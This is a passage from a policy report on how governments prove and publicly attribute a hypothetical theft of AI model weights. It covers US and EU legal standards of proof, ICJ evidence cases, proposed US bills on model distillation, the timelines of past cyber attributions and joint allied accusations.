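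If the company sues, judges ask whether "substantial evidence" supports the Treasury's finding. Despite its name, this test requires only as much evidence as a reasonable person might accept as adequate. The Supreme Court has held that evidence can meet the test even if someone could also draw the opposite conclusion from it. A judge who thought a criminal gang was the more likely thief could still have to uphold sanctions based on a finding that a state contractor did it.

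The target may never see the best evidence against it, because the emergency powers law behind the order lets the government show classified material to the judge alone. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a freeze on the assets of an Islamic charity, the Islamic American Relief Agency, although it conceded that the unclassified evidence was "not overwhelming". In 2011 another appeals court found that the Treasury should have done more to let a second charity, Al Haramain, answer the secret evidence, for instance by giving it an unclassified summary, but the court left the designation in place. Both charities had offices in the United States. A foreign hacking company with no property or presence there might not be able to claim even these modest protections.

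Judges sometimes refuse to defer to the government. In January 2021 the Pentagon put the phone maker Xiaomi on a separate list of companies that it linked to China's military. Its main evidence was that Xiaomi was investing in 5G and artificial intelligence, and that its founder had received an award from a Chinese ministry. A federal judge noted that hundreds of other entrepreneurs had received the same award and suspended the listing in March. Xiaomi won because the evidence was so poor, so its case would be of little help to a company if the government had a plausible intercepted communication as evidence.

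European courts require more proof. Under the EU's cyber sanctions regime, created in 2019, member governments must agree unanimously on each name, and anyone they list can challenge the listing in the EU's General Court. In the case of Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman accused of supporting al-Qaeda, the Court of Justice held in 2013 that judges must check whether a listing has a "sufficiently solid factual basis". The authorities must prove at least one reason that would justify the listing by itself, because the target can't be expected to prove a negative.

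The EU courts accept that some evidence must stay secret, and they can examine it themselves and consider whether the target should get a summary. But a government that shows them nothing will probably lose. EU member governments sanctioned Fulmen, an Iranian company, for allegedly installing electrical equipment at a nuclear site, and argued that they couldn't disclose the confidential information behind the claim. They gave the judges neither the evidence nor a summary, and in 2013 the Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the sanctions.

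This would matter if the proof of a model theft were an American intercept. EU governments might find it convincing in a private briefing, but if Washington refused to let them show it to the court, they could not rely on it to defend the sanctions. They would do better to base the listing on bank records or a detailed indictment. When the EU sanctioned the North Korean front company Chosun Expo in 2020, it cited several of the attacks described in the American complaint against Park Jin Hyok, made public almost two years earlier.

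The EU can also impose sanctions without attributing the attack to a foreign state, which is one of the hardest steps. Under its 2019 decision, sanctioning a person or company does not amount to such an attribution, and each member government decides for itself whether to make one. The EU could therefore sanction a contractor for stealing weights without saying who hired it.

The American system is better suited to cases that rest on secret sources, and the European one is more likely to catch a mistake. Judges have some reason to defer to intelligence agencies, which know far more about hacking groups. But deference makes most sense when the agencies have argued the case thoroughly among themselves, and a judge reading a one-sided file can't easily tell whether they have.

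### Indictment and conviction

Prosecutors need little evidence to get a federal indictment, though an indictment sounds more authoritative than a sanctions notice. They present their case in secret to a grand jury of 16 to 23 people, at least 12 of whom must find probable cause to believe that the suspect committed the crime. In 2014 the Supreme Court described probable cause as "not a high bar". Prosecutors can use hearsay, and federal law does not require them to present evidence that favors the suspect.

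A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than the probable cause needed for an indictment. Courts avoid putting figures on either standard, but C. M. A. McCauliff surveyed American federal judges for a 1982 article. On average, they put proof beyond a reasonable doubt at about 90% certainty and probable cause at a little under 50%. If grand jurors think the same way, they can properly indict a foreign officer they believe is slightly more likely to be innocent than guilty.

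In practice prosecutors aim for more than probable cause. The Justice Department's manual tells them to bring charges only if they believe that admissible evidence will probably be enough to convict. That is a useful safeguard, but federal courts don't start a trial without the defendant, so when the defendant is an intelligence officer in Shanghai or Moscow, nobody outside the department will test whether prosecutors met that standard. The indictments of Unit 61398's officers and of the GRU's hackers therefore established only probable cause, however detailed they were. So did the complaint against Park, which needed only a judge's agreement that there was probable cause to arrest him.

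Suspects occasionally end up in court. Belgium arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, and extradited him to the United States in 2018. An Ohio jury convicted him in 2021 of plotting to steal aviation trade secrets, including jet engine technology. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for taking confidential files about the company's AI technology. Ding was an insider living in California, so the government could arrest and try him.

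Economic espionage is a separate crime from ordinary trade secret theft. Prosecutors must prove that the thief intended the theft to benefit a foreign government or one of its agents or instrumentalities, or knew that it would. They don't have to prove that the government asked for it. In the hypothetical, a jury could find the contractor who resigned guilty of stealing the weights to benefit a foreign state even if no official there had heard of him. The verdict would be the best-tested evidence about the contractor, but it wouldn't establish that the state ordered the theft.

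A trial also makes secrets harder to keep. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can let prosecutors replace a classified document with a summary or an admission of certain facts, as long as the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If the judge finds that no substitute is adequate, the government may have to choose between revealing a wiretap and dropping the charge.

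### Countermeasures and force

A victim state does not have to convince a grand jury before taking a countermeasure, such as breaking into the thief's servers and wiping them. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility allow countermeasures only against a state that actually committed a wrongful act, but they do not address questions of evidence. The closest thing to guidance comes from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which has judged several accusations between states but has not always described the required proof in the same words.

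The court's first case, Corfu Channel, concerned mines that damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors in Albanian waters in 1946. One of Britain's claims was that Yugoslavia had laid the mines with Albania's help. In 1949 the court ruled that so serious a charge against a state required "a degree of certainty that has not been reached here". It still held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, because Albania's coastal lookouts would have seen anyone laying the mines.

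The judges accepted that a victim often cannot get evidence from another state's territory, so they let it rely more freely on circumstantial evidence. But the inferences had to leave "no room for reasonable doubt", and Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines. Similarly, if hackers used servers in a country, that is weak evidence that its government knew about the hacking. It would be stronger evidence if the government was known to monitor those servers as carefully as Albania watched its coast.

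Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice over its support for the contras. The United States stopped taking part in the case, but the court still had to satisfy itself that "convincing evidence" supported Nicaragua's factual claims. In its 1986 judgment, the court also warned that many press reports of the same event may go back to one source, and are then worth no more as evidence than that source. Analysts of cyberattacks could apply the same caution. If the State Department's warnings of April 2026 rested on Anthropic's records, for example, they would be worth no more as evidence than those records.

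The Oil Platforms case is the most useful for a state thinking about retaliation, because it concerned retaliation that had already taken place. In October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, an American-flagged tanker, near Kuwait. The following April a mine damaged an American warship, the *Samuel B. Roberts*. The United States blamed Iran for both and destroyed Iranian oil platforms in response. Iran sued, and the United States argued that it had acted in self-defence.

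In 2003 the court found the evidence that Iran had fired the missile "not sufficient". Iran blamed Iraq, with which it was at war. The evidence about the mine was stronger, because Navy divers had found other mines in the area with serial numbers that matched known Iranian ones. The judges called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". The court therefore rejected the United States' claim of self-defence, but it did not hold the United States liable, because the attacks had not violated the commercial treaty that Iran was suing under. Analysts rely on matches similar to the serial numbers when they link malware to a known group.

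The International Court of Justice has variously required proof that leaves "no room for reasonable doubt", "convincing" evidence and "sufficient" evidence, without explaining how these differ. Rosalyn Higgins, one of the judges in Oil Platforms, complained about this in a separate opinion. She could find general agreement only that a graver charge requires more confidence in the evidence. Jeremy Davis's *Developing Applicable Standards of Proof for Peacetime Cyber Attribution*, a 2022 paper for the CCDCOE in Estonia, argues for setting clearer standards, but states that might one day need to retaliate have little incentive to agree to them.

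A state considering force in response to a model theft may never need to settle the question of proof. Article 51 of the UN Charter allows self-defence only against an armed attack, a term the ICJ in 1986 reserved for the gravest uses of force. Copying a file causes no death or destruction, so even conclusive proof that a foreign president ordered the theft would almost certainly not entitle the victim to bomb the data centre running the copy.

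The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international lawyers of how existing law applies to cyber operations, gives a more practical test for other responses. A state should act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances, considering how reliable, direct and specific its information is, how much of it there is, and how important the right at stake is. Good human intelligence can make up for weak technical evidence. The manual isn't binding, but Brian Egan, then the State Department's legal adviser, took much the same position in 2016, saying that each state judges the facts for itself and that "absolute certainty" cannot be required.

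A reasonable belief does not protect a state that turns out to be wrong. The International Law Commission's commentary says that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk. Suppose the United States wipes servers belonging to a foreign ministry and later learns that a criminal gang had hijacked them. The ministry's government had not wronged the United States, so the American operation was not a countermeasure. It may have been an unlawful act for which the United States would owe compensation, even if every analyst had agreed on the attribution at the time.

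A state may lawfully expel a diplomat or cancel a visit whether or not it has been wronged, so doing either because of a mistaken attribution is unfair but not illegal. This is probably one reason governments prefer these milder measures and seldom describe anything they do as a countermeasure.

### Whether a state must show its evidence

In 2015 a group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed in a report to the United Nations that accusations of wrongful acts against states "should be substantiated". Accused governments like to quote this, but the experts worded it as a recommendation and did not say whether the accuser had to show its evidence to anyone or just have it.

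Several Western governments have since rejected any duty to publish their evidence. Egan said in 2016 that international law did not require a state to reveal its evidence before acting, though the state might face political pressure to do so. Jeremy Wright, then the British attorney general, said the same in 2018, and France took a similar position in 2019. The *Tallinn Manual* also found too little state practice to establish such a duty, although it said publishing could be prudent.

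These governments seem to be right about the law as it stands, though they have an obvious interest in the answer because they make most of the accusations and have the most wiretaps to protect. No treaty contains the duty, and custom can hardly have created it while the main accusers deny it exists.

If the dispute reaches a court, however, judges can rely only on the evidence before them. In Corfu Channel, Britain refused to hand over some naval orders, citing secrecy, and the International Court of Justice did not hold the refusal against it. In Oil Platforms, however, the United States lost its self-defence argument because its evidence was insufficient. Few states would face this problem over a stolen model, since the court can hear a case only if both sides have accepted its jurisdiction.

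### Two bills on copying AI models

Congress is considering whether to write special rules for AI. Using fraudulent accounts probably already breaks American computer crime law, but the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, doubts that existing laws are enough against large, state-affiliated campaigns. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283) in April. Senator Bill Hagerty and three colleagues from both parties introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act of 2026* in August.

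Both bills would have officials identify foreigners who carry out a "model extraction attack", meaning the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The attacker must have bypassed the owner's access controls, used false credentials or broken terms of service that forbid training other models this way. The bills differ mainly in what happens to those identified.

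| | H.R. 8283 (House) | BLADE Act (Senate) |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the activity | May be inferred from the "totality of circumstances" | The same |
| Role of governments | Officials identify agencies that gave "material assistance" | The same |
| Standard of proof | None stated | None stated |
| Entity List | A committee votes on attackers identified after the first assessment | Commerce must add everyone identified |
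| Freezing assets | The president may | The president must, unless he grants a waiver |

The clause about purpose helps because a company that sends a model millions of questions will rarely have written down, anywhere an American investigator can read it, that it means to train a rival. The bills let officials infer this purpose from the volume and timing of the questions, their concentration on particular skills, the coordinated use of many accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule. Anthropic's evidence about the timing of MiniMax's traffic would be almost exactly this kind of evidence.

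But such patterns can mislead, because the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded to Claude would also have produced heavy traffic, whether or not Moonshot trained on the answers. More importantly, the clause covers only the purpose of the activity, so it doesn't help officials decide who was behind an account bought from a reseller. Neither bill specifies how sure they must be about that.

The clause on governments raises similar doubts. Officials would have to name any agency of a government such as China's or Russia's that had given the copiers material assistance. That goes further than the September advisory, which suggested that Beijing was "likely" aware. But the finding would carry no penalty of its own, and assistance alone would not make the copying an act of the state under international law. The clause would mainly make the intelligence agencies look for an answer and give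 it to Congress, in a classified annex if necessary.

In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado (2026) supports the House bill but calls for stronger rules of evidence. She expects the government to draw up the bill's public list of attackers largely from what AI companies disclose, without independent checks. She proposes that each entry come with a public summary of the evidence, even if the sources stay secret. This is a modest request, close to what the appeals court wanted for Al Haramain. As introduced, however, the bill forbids officials to publish a company's confidential information without its permission, so the company that made the accusation could keep much of the evidence private.

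Maldonado also objects that the definition depends on terms of service, which each company writes and can change at any time. This matters more because both bills cover any foreign person who carries out an extraction attack, wherever he is based. A French start-up that trained a small model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, could be covered. CyberScoop's *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (2026) describes a separate House bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology work out what a distillation attack is and how it differs from ordinary sharing among developers. It would be sensible to do that before attaching penalties to the term.

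Under the Senate bill, the French start-up would face mandatory penalties. Hagerty's office said the bill would "authorize" export controls and sanctions, but the text says that officials "shall" impose them. The president could waive them by certifying to Congress that a waiver was in the national interest. Senators might want to require action because the administration hesitated over DeepSeek in June. But if identifying a company automatically triggers sanctions, officials with moderate evidence can no longer name it and delay the sanctions. They may keep quiet about cases that the public ought to hear about, or overstate their certainty because the penalty is popular.

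The House bill leaves more room for judgement. Oddly, it requires the committee to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List only if they are identified after the government has finished its first assessment. Labs found to have copied models in 2025 or 2026 could have their assets frozen, but the committee wouldn't have to vote on listing them. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to affect very few additional people and companies.

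The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 in April by 43 votes to none, according to the legislation tracker The Lobby, which lists passage by the full House as pending. In June Huizenga offered the text again as an amendment to a larger bill, this time with the Commerce Department in charge of the assessment instead of the State Department. The Senate sent the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee on 5 August, according to GovInfo, the government's document archive. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, is one of the sponsors. Any bill not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

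Both bills may fail to cover the hypothetical theft. They protect only "closed-source" models, which they define partly as models that customers reach through an interface under terms of service. The stolen model was unreleased and had no customers. The House bill also describes the attack as "querying", but someone can copy a file of weights without querying the model. To punish the theft, officials would probably have to use the 2015 executive order and show that whoever was using the weights knew where they came from.

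## The time between detecting a theft and answering it

Gathering proof for any of these responses takes time, and the thief has the model throughout. The wait has four parts: from break-in to detection, from detection to a private conclusion about who was responsible, from that conclusion to a public accusation, and from accusation to penalty. In the hypothetical theft, the company noticed within weeks that terabytes had been taken, and officials in Washington are still working towards a private conclusion.

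The steps don't always come in this order. A government can expel a spy months before it tells the public why, or never make a public accusation.

### How long past cases took

The table covers eight well-known cases and the theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency. Brackets show the time since the previous step. Governments seldom reveal when they privately reached a conclusion, so most dates for that step come from press leaks, and the agencies may have decided earlier.

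| Case | Noticed | Private conclusion | Public accusation | First penalty | From noticing to accusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures | 24 Nov 2014 (2 months after break-in) | By 17 Dec 2014 (3 weeks) | 19 Dec 2014 (2 days) | 2 Jan 2015 (2 weeks) | 25 days |
| Democratic Party | May 2016 (10 months) | By 26 Jul 2016 (2–3 months) | 7 Oct 2016 (10 weeks) | 29 Dec 2016 (12 weeks) | 5 months |
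| WannaCry | 12 May 2017 (at once) | Early Jun 2017 (4 weeks) | 19 Dec 2017 (6 months) | 6 Sep 2018 (8½ months) | 7 months |
| NotPetya | 27 Jun 2017 (10 weeks) | Nov 2017 (4–5 months) | 15 Feb 2018 (3 months) | 15 Mar 2018 (4 weeks) | 7½ months |
| SolarWinds | Early Dec 2020 (9 months) | By 5 Jan 2021 (4 weeks) | 15 Apr 2021 (14 weeks) | Same day | 4 months |
| Microsoft Exchange | 2 Mar 2021 (2 months) | Unknown | 19 Jul 2021 | Jul 2025 (4 years) | 4½ months |
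| Viasat | 24 Feb 2022 (at once) | By 24 Mar 2022 (4 weeks) | 10 May 2022 (7 weeks) | None announced with the accusation | 2½ months |
| Iranian ministry hackers | Unknown (active since 2023) | Unknown | Mid-Aug 2026 | 24 Aug 2026 (about a week) | Unknown |
| OPM personnel records | Apr 2015 (11 months) | By Jun 2015 (2 months) | None formal | None announced | No formal accusation |

Hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into servers around the world that ran Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Russian hackers disabled the modems of Viasat, an American satellite company, as Russia invaded Ukraine. In the Iranian case, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned at least six men accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry, a week after prosecutors charged four of them.

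In the seven cases with both dates, the median time from noticing the intrusion to publicly accusing a state was about four and a half months. Other ways of counting change the median little. It rises to about five months if the Exchange case is counted from January 2021, when security researchers saw the first attacks, two months before Microsoft disclosed them. Treating the OPM theft as never having led to a public accusation has a similar effect.

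*国家のサイバー攻撃とパブリック・アトリビューション* (Seto 瀬戸, 2021), a commentary for Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, gives a longer average of five to seven months for accusations made since 2017 by the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. This average omits the two fastest cases in the table, because Sony came before 2017 and Viasat came after the commentary was published.

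The agencies often had a tentative answer long before the public accusation. They had one within about a month in four of the six accusations for which the date of the private conclusion is known. The Washington Post reported in June 2017 that the NSA had linked WannaCry to North Korea with "moderate confidence", six months before the White House did so publicly. In the SolarWinds case, American agencies published their tentative answer on 5 January 2021, saying the hackers were "likely Russian in origin", but the government did not blame Russia's SVR until April. The extra months may have made the agencies surer of answers they already had.

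Penalties followed within about a month in half of the eight cases. The longest delay ended in July 2025, when Italian police arrested a Chinese man whom American prosecutors accused of taking part in the Exchange hacking.

How soon victims detect an intrusion depends heavily on what the intruders want. Victims of WannaCry and the Viasat attack noticed at once because their equipment stopped working. Spies were in the networks of the Democratic Party, OPM and SolarWinds' customers for nine to eleven months before anyone noticed. Someone copying a model's weights has no reason to break anything, so the spying cases are the better guide to how long detection would take. Detection can take much longer. Kapko reports that QTFY's tools gave intruders undetected access to sensitive networks for more than eight years, even though some of the organisations under attack had complained.

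The sample consists of famous cases, mostly accusations by the United States. It leaves out intrusions that nobody has noticed, that analysts never attributed, or that governments raised only in private. The median therefore describes successful attributions, and a victim starting an investigation can't know whether its case will be one of them.

The OPM theft shows that a government can conclude who was responsible without making an accusation. The thieves took personnel records and security clearance files covering more than 20 million people. In June 2015 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the "leading suspect", but the next month The Washington Post reported that the administration had decided not to blame China formally. This was partly because it might have had to reveal how it knew, and partly because American agencies carry out the same kind of espionage.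 In February 2020 the attorney general, William Barr, described the theft as China's work while announcing charges over a different theft.

### What governments do with the time

*Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) describes how governments decide whether to name a culprit, but it doesn't give a timetable. Under its framework, a government should decide in advance what it wants from public attribution, such as discouraging further attacks or helping other victims defend themselves. When an intrusion occurs, the government weighs the intelligence it has and might lose, how serious the intrusion was, the diplomatic situation, and what it could do after naming the culprit.

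Egloff comes closer to describing stages in *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations. He separates sense-making, or establishing what happened, from meaning-making, which concerns how others understand it. Roughly, officials do the first before they reach a private conclusion and the second afterwards. Time spent on sense-making usually improves the judgement, whereas meaning-making may make an accusation more effective but rarely makes it more likely to be correct.

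Forensic work is the best reason to wait. Analysts need weeks to compare code and trace servers, and investigators may need months to get records from other countries. But they should ask for those records immediately, because internet providers delete them. American law lets investigators require a provider to keep existing records for 90 days while they apply for a warrant, even before they have a suspect. A request to a provider abroad may have to go through that provider's government.

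Delaying an accusation to protect sources is more debatable. According to Egloff and Smeets, a government will probably want to go public only after it has learned as much as it can from watching the intruder. But there is nearly always more to learn, so an agency could use this argument to postpone an accusation indefinitely. After a model theft, officials might do better to agree on a date by which the agency must show it is still learning something useful.

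Only some disputes between agencies can improve an attribution. If the FBI thinks the contractor in the hypothetical sold his password and the NSA thinks a foreign service stole it, they should keep arguing, because one of them is wrong. If they agree about the culprit but the NSA wants to protect an operation that an announcement would expose, further argument won't improve the attribution, but it may still be worthwhile because the operation could matter more than the announcement.

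Charges and sanctions take longer to prepare than a statement, as Seto notes, because they may have to survive a challenge in court. Investigators looking for evidence they can show a judge may find independent support for what they learned from an intercept, but they may also spend months proving something everyone in the government already believes.

Coordination with allies can delay an accusation even when the evidence is overwhelming. On 13 April 2018, acting on a British tip, Dutch officers caught four GRU men in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The men had equipment for breaking into the OPCW's network, and the Dutch later displayed a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport. The Netherlands expelled the men but did not make the case public until 4 October.

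Egloff and Smeets report that the Dutch used part of those six months to help Britain and the United States persuade other governments to speak out. American prosecutors announced charges against seven GRU officers, including the four men, on the same day as the Dutch press conference. The delay did little to improve a judgement that was already nearly certain, but it won the accusation more support, partly because nothing leaked. A government facing press reports about a stolen AI model would probably have less control over the timing.

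Waiting for allies improves the attribution itself only if they have evidence of their own, for instance from a server on their territory.

Diplomatic timing has the least to do with whether an accusation is correct, though there may be good political reasons either to accuse or to wait. The United States announced charges against five officers of Unit 61398 in May 2014, while preparing for a summit between the American and Chinese presidents. According to Egloff and Smeets, this gave Washington leverage and sped up talks about hacking. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the Obama administration hesitated to accuse Russia in 2016 partly because it feared that the warning itself would weaken confidence in the election.

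Some of the delay is avoidable. Rupp and Paulus cite a recommendation from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, an international group of experts, that governments set up and practise their attribution procedures in advance. Officials could then spend less time working out who must approve a statement, and analysts would not have to rush. Officials could also settle practical questions beforehand. For example, Rupp and Paulus mention that naming a state may affect whether a victim can claim insurance for its losses.

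Nor does a long investigation guarantee an accurate announcement, as the Justice Department's correction in the QTFY case showed.

### What delay costs after a model theft

The OPM records were still useful to a foreign intelligence service years after the theft, because fingerprints and family relationships rarely change. An AI model becomes outdated much faster. METR, the AI evaluation organisation, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR report from November, estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon of the best models would grow by a factor of 2^(t ÷ 3.6) over a delay of t months.

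| Delay | Comparable wait | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 days | Sony, from noticing to accusation | 0.2 | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | SolarWinds, from noticing to accusation | 1.1 | 2.2 times |
| 7½ months | NotPetya, from noticing to accusation | 2.1 | 4.2 times |
| 13 months | SolarWinds, from first infections to accusation | 3.6 | 12 times |

If the American government took four months to accuse someone of the hypothetical theft, the best models by then could handle tasks about 2.2 times as long as when the company noticed it. If the thief had also gone unnoticed for nine months, as in the SolarWinds case, the models could handle tasks about 12 times as long as at the time of the break-in. Detecting a theft sooner could therefore save more time than speeding up the accusation.

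The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. A 10% change either way would put the four-month factor between about 2.0 and 2.4. The horizons were much less certain, and ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, which might distort the trend.

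The factor is harder to translate into the value of a stolen model. Fithian (2026) compared 26 AI models on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that equal multiples do not always represent equal progress. Going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model with 2.2 times its predecessor's horizon is not necessarily 2.2 times as useful, so the predecessor may not have lost more than half its value.

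Progress also differs between kinds of work. METR's time horizons come largely from software tasks whose results a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse on tasks requiring judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. A stolen model might therefore fall behind quickly at programming but more slowly at tasks such as assessing intelligence reports.

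As other models improve, the stolen model's advantage over them shrinks, but it can still do everything it could on the day of the theft. If it can find flaws in a bank's software, it can keep doing so until the bank fixes them, even if a better model appears. The hypothetical model was also unreleased, so it might start out ahead of the public models that METR tests, and rivals would need time to catch up.

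Meanwhile, the thief may also use the stolen model to help build its successor, by having it write code and run experiments. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's study of how much AI speeds up this work at Anthropic. METR's main finding was that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. Its range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast.

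If a stolen model gave the thief's own laboratory the same boost, the laboratory would make as much progress in four months as it previously made in about eight, or in five to twelve across METR's range. This probably overstates the thief's gain, since Anthropic has its own engineers and enormous computing power, and AI was probably not the only cause of the faster progress. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

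Even a modest boost would limit what a late penalty can achieve. Once the thief had trained a successor to the stolen model, he would keep it even if the United States somehow got every stolen copy deleted. Restricting his access to chips early could slow the training, while sanctions a year later might mainly serve as a warning to others.

The distillation accusations of 2026 suggest that governments have not yet adjusted to this pace. Six and a half months passed between Anthropic's public accusation in February and the advisory from the NSA, CISA and the FBI in September. At METR's rate, time horizons grew by a factor of about three and a half over that period.

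## Accusations made jointly by allied governments

A joint attribution is a public attribution that several governments issue together or endorse in coordinated statements. No foreign government signed the September 2026 advisory in which American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation. This was a little unusual, because several governments now often sign accusations against Russia and China. Whether a long list of signatories indicates strong evidence depends on what each government checked before it signed, though readers tend to assume it does.

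Rupp and Paulus traced the growth of joint accusations in a sample of 164 official accusations, of which the United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan six. They compared the accusations on 13 points, such as which ministry made each one, how precisely it named the culprit and whether it worked with other countries. The four governments coordinated in three main ways. They accused a state together with others, supported another government's accusation (with or without an assessment of their own), or endorsed one after it came out. In the years before the study appeared in 2023, they mostly accused together. Because two thirds of the sample is American, the study provides little evidence about how smaller allies decide whether to join.

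*Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) found that coordinated attributions were associated with close alliances and intelligence-sharing agreements. So the governments most likely to join an accusation are also the most likely to have read the same intelligence.

### How governments put one together

Usually one government reaches a conclusion first, often because it was the victim. It then shares the raw evidence, a summary or only the conclusion with its allies. Their agencies can compare this with their own intelligence or take it on trust. Diplomats then negotiate the wording of the joint accusation and agree on a date for releasing it.

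Most of the work on joint accusations happens in secret, but the EU publishes the agendas of the working party that drafts its statements on hacking. The Elcano Royal Institute's *The limits of like-mindedness in cyberspace* uses those agendas to reconstruct two cases. One is the SolarWinds compromise, which the working party took up on 18 March 2021. It agreed on a text eight days later, and the EU held that text until 15 April, when the United States announced its sanctions. Eight days gave the 27 governments little time to investigate, but they didn't need to, because the text only reported what the United States had concluded.

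The other case was Ghostwriter, a campaign of hacked accounts and fabricated stories that had hit Poland hard. Poland asked for an EU response in June 2021, after emails from the prime minister's chief of staff appeared online. The working party seems to have discussed the request up to three times and then dropped it. A senior European Commission official told Politico that Poland's information "didn't shed new light" on who was responsible. Germany raised the same campaign on 15 September, shortly before its federal election. The EU issued a declaration within nine days, but wrote only that "some" member states associated the activity with the Russian state.

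Germany may have brought better evidence, since its government had already publicly blamed the GRU. Being the EU's largest member may also have helped. Poland's experience suggests that being the main victim is not enough to get allies to sign a joint accusation.

### Who agreed to what over SolarWinds

An ally can endorse an accusation to different degrees. It can make its own attribution, backed by its analysts' judgement. It can support another government's attribution, or express solidarity with the victim without saying who was responsible. Its cyber agency can also sign a technical advisory, which tells companies how to protect themselves and may describe the hackers, but does not commit the ally's foreign minister to a protest or a penalty.

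The statements on SolarWinds in April 2021 covered most of this range:

| Who | Position on responsibility | Degree of endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The SVR did it, with high confidence | Own attribution |
| United Kingdom | The SVR was behind it | Own attribution |
| Canada | APT29 did it, and "almost certainly" belongs to Russian intelligence | Own attribution |
| NATO | "The United States and other Allies assess" that the evidence points to Russia | Support |
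| Lithuania | American services attribute it to the SVR | Support and solidarity |
| EU | "The United States assesses" that Russia did it | Solidarity |
| Norway | Joined the EU declaration a week later | Solidarity |

Of the governments that blamed Russia for the SolarWinds attack, only the United States announced penalties that day. It expelled ten people from Russia's diplomatic mission and imposed sanctions, although SecurityWeek's *More Countries Officially Blame Russia for SolarWinds Attack* notes that these penalties also responded to Russian interference in the 2020 election. The UK government's *UK and US expose global campaign of malign activity* blamed the SVR directly. Canada was the most precise about its doubts, stating flatly that APT29 was responsible and attaching a probability only to the group's link to the Russian government, which is often harder to establish.

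The EU's SolarWinds declaration expressed solidarity with the United States over the operation's "impact" but did not condemn the operation itself, as Schuetze and de Liedekerke point out in *The EU's Response to SolarWinds*. They take this to mean that the EU does not object to this type of activity in itself, which makes sense if its members also spy. The declaration did cite Washington's attribution, however, and according to the Elcano Royal Institute, the EU had never before cited another government's attribution in such a declaration. The Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *EU-erklæring om solidaritet med USA* (2021) reproduces the text that Norway joined.

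### The attack on Poland's power grid

On 29 December 2025, hackers attacked at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a plant that heats almost half a million homes and businesses. They damaged equipment but failed to cut off power or heat. On 13 July 2026, Britain and the EU jointly blamed Centre 16, a signals intelligence unit of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The EU's sanctions envoy told the Kyiv Independent that the two had never before aligned their sanctions ahead of an announcement (*EU, UK impose first-ever joint sanctions against Russian cyber-war complex*, 2026).

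The penalties did not closely match the accusation. The UK government's *UK and EU strike Russian cyber networks with new sanctions* lists 24 people and organisations, including senior GRU officers and staff of a propaganda outlet, but identifies none of them as belonging to the FSB's Centre 16. The EU sanctioned nine people and four organisations, and it also mentioned GRU officers but nobody from Centre 16. The UK and EU therefore needed one body of evidence to name the attacker and another to justify the sanctions.

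The same day, the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, issued a statement that strongly condemned Russia's "persistent malicious cyber activities" but did not mention Poland, the FSB or Centre 16. It did "take note of" the British and EU statements, according to the text in HSToday's *NATO’s North Atlantic Council Condems Russia’s Malicious Cyber Activities*. In diplomatic drafting, that phrase conventionally implies neither approval nor disapproval. The council decides by consensus, so its statements are limited to wording that every member will accept.

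NATO has used slightly more supportive verbs before. In 2021 it "acknowledged" statements by allies such as Canada, Britain and the United States that blamed China for the Microsoft Exchange hacking. In its *Statement of condemnation by the North Atlantic Council* (2025), NATO "recognised" that four allies had blamed the GRU for other attacks. NATO did not claim in any of these cases to have worked out for itself who was responsible.

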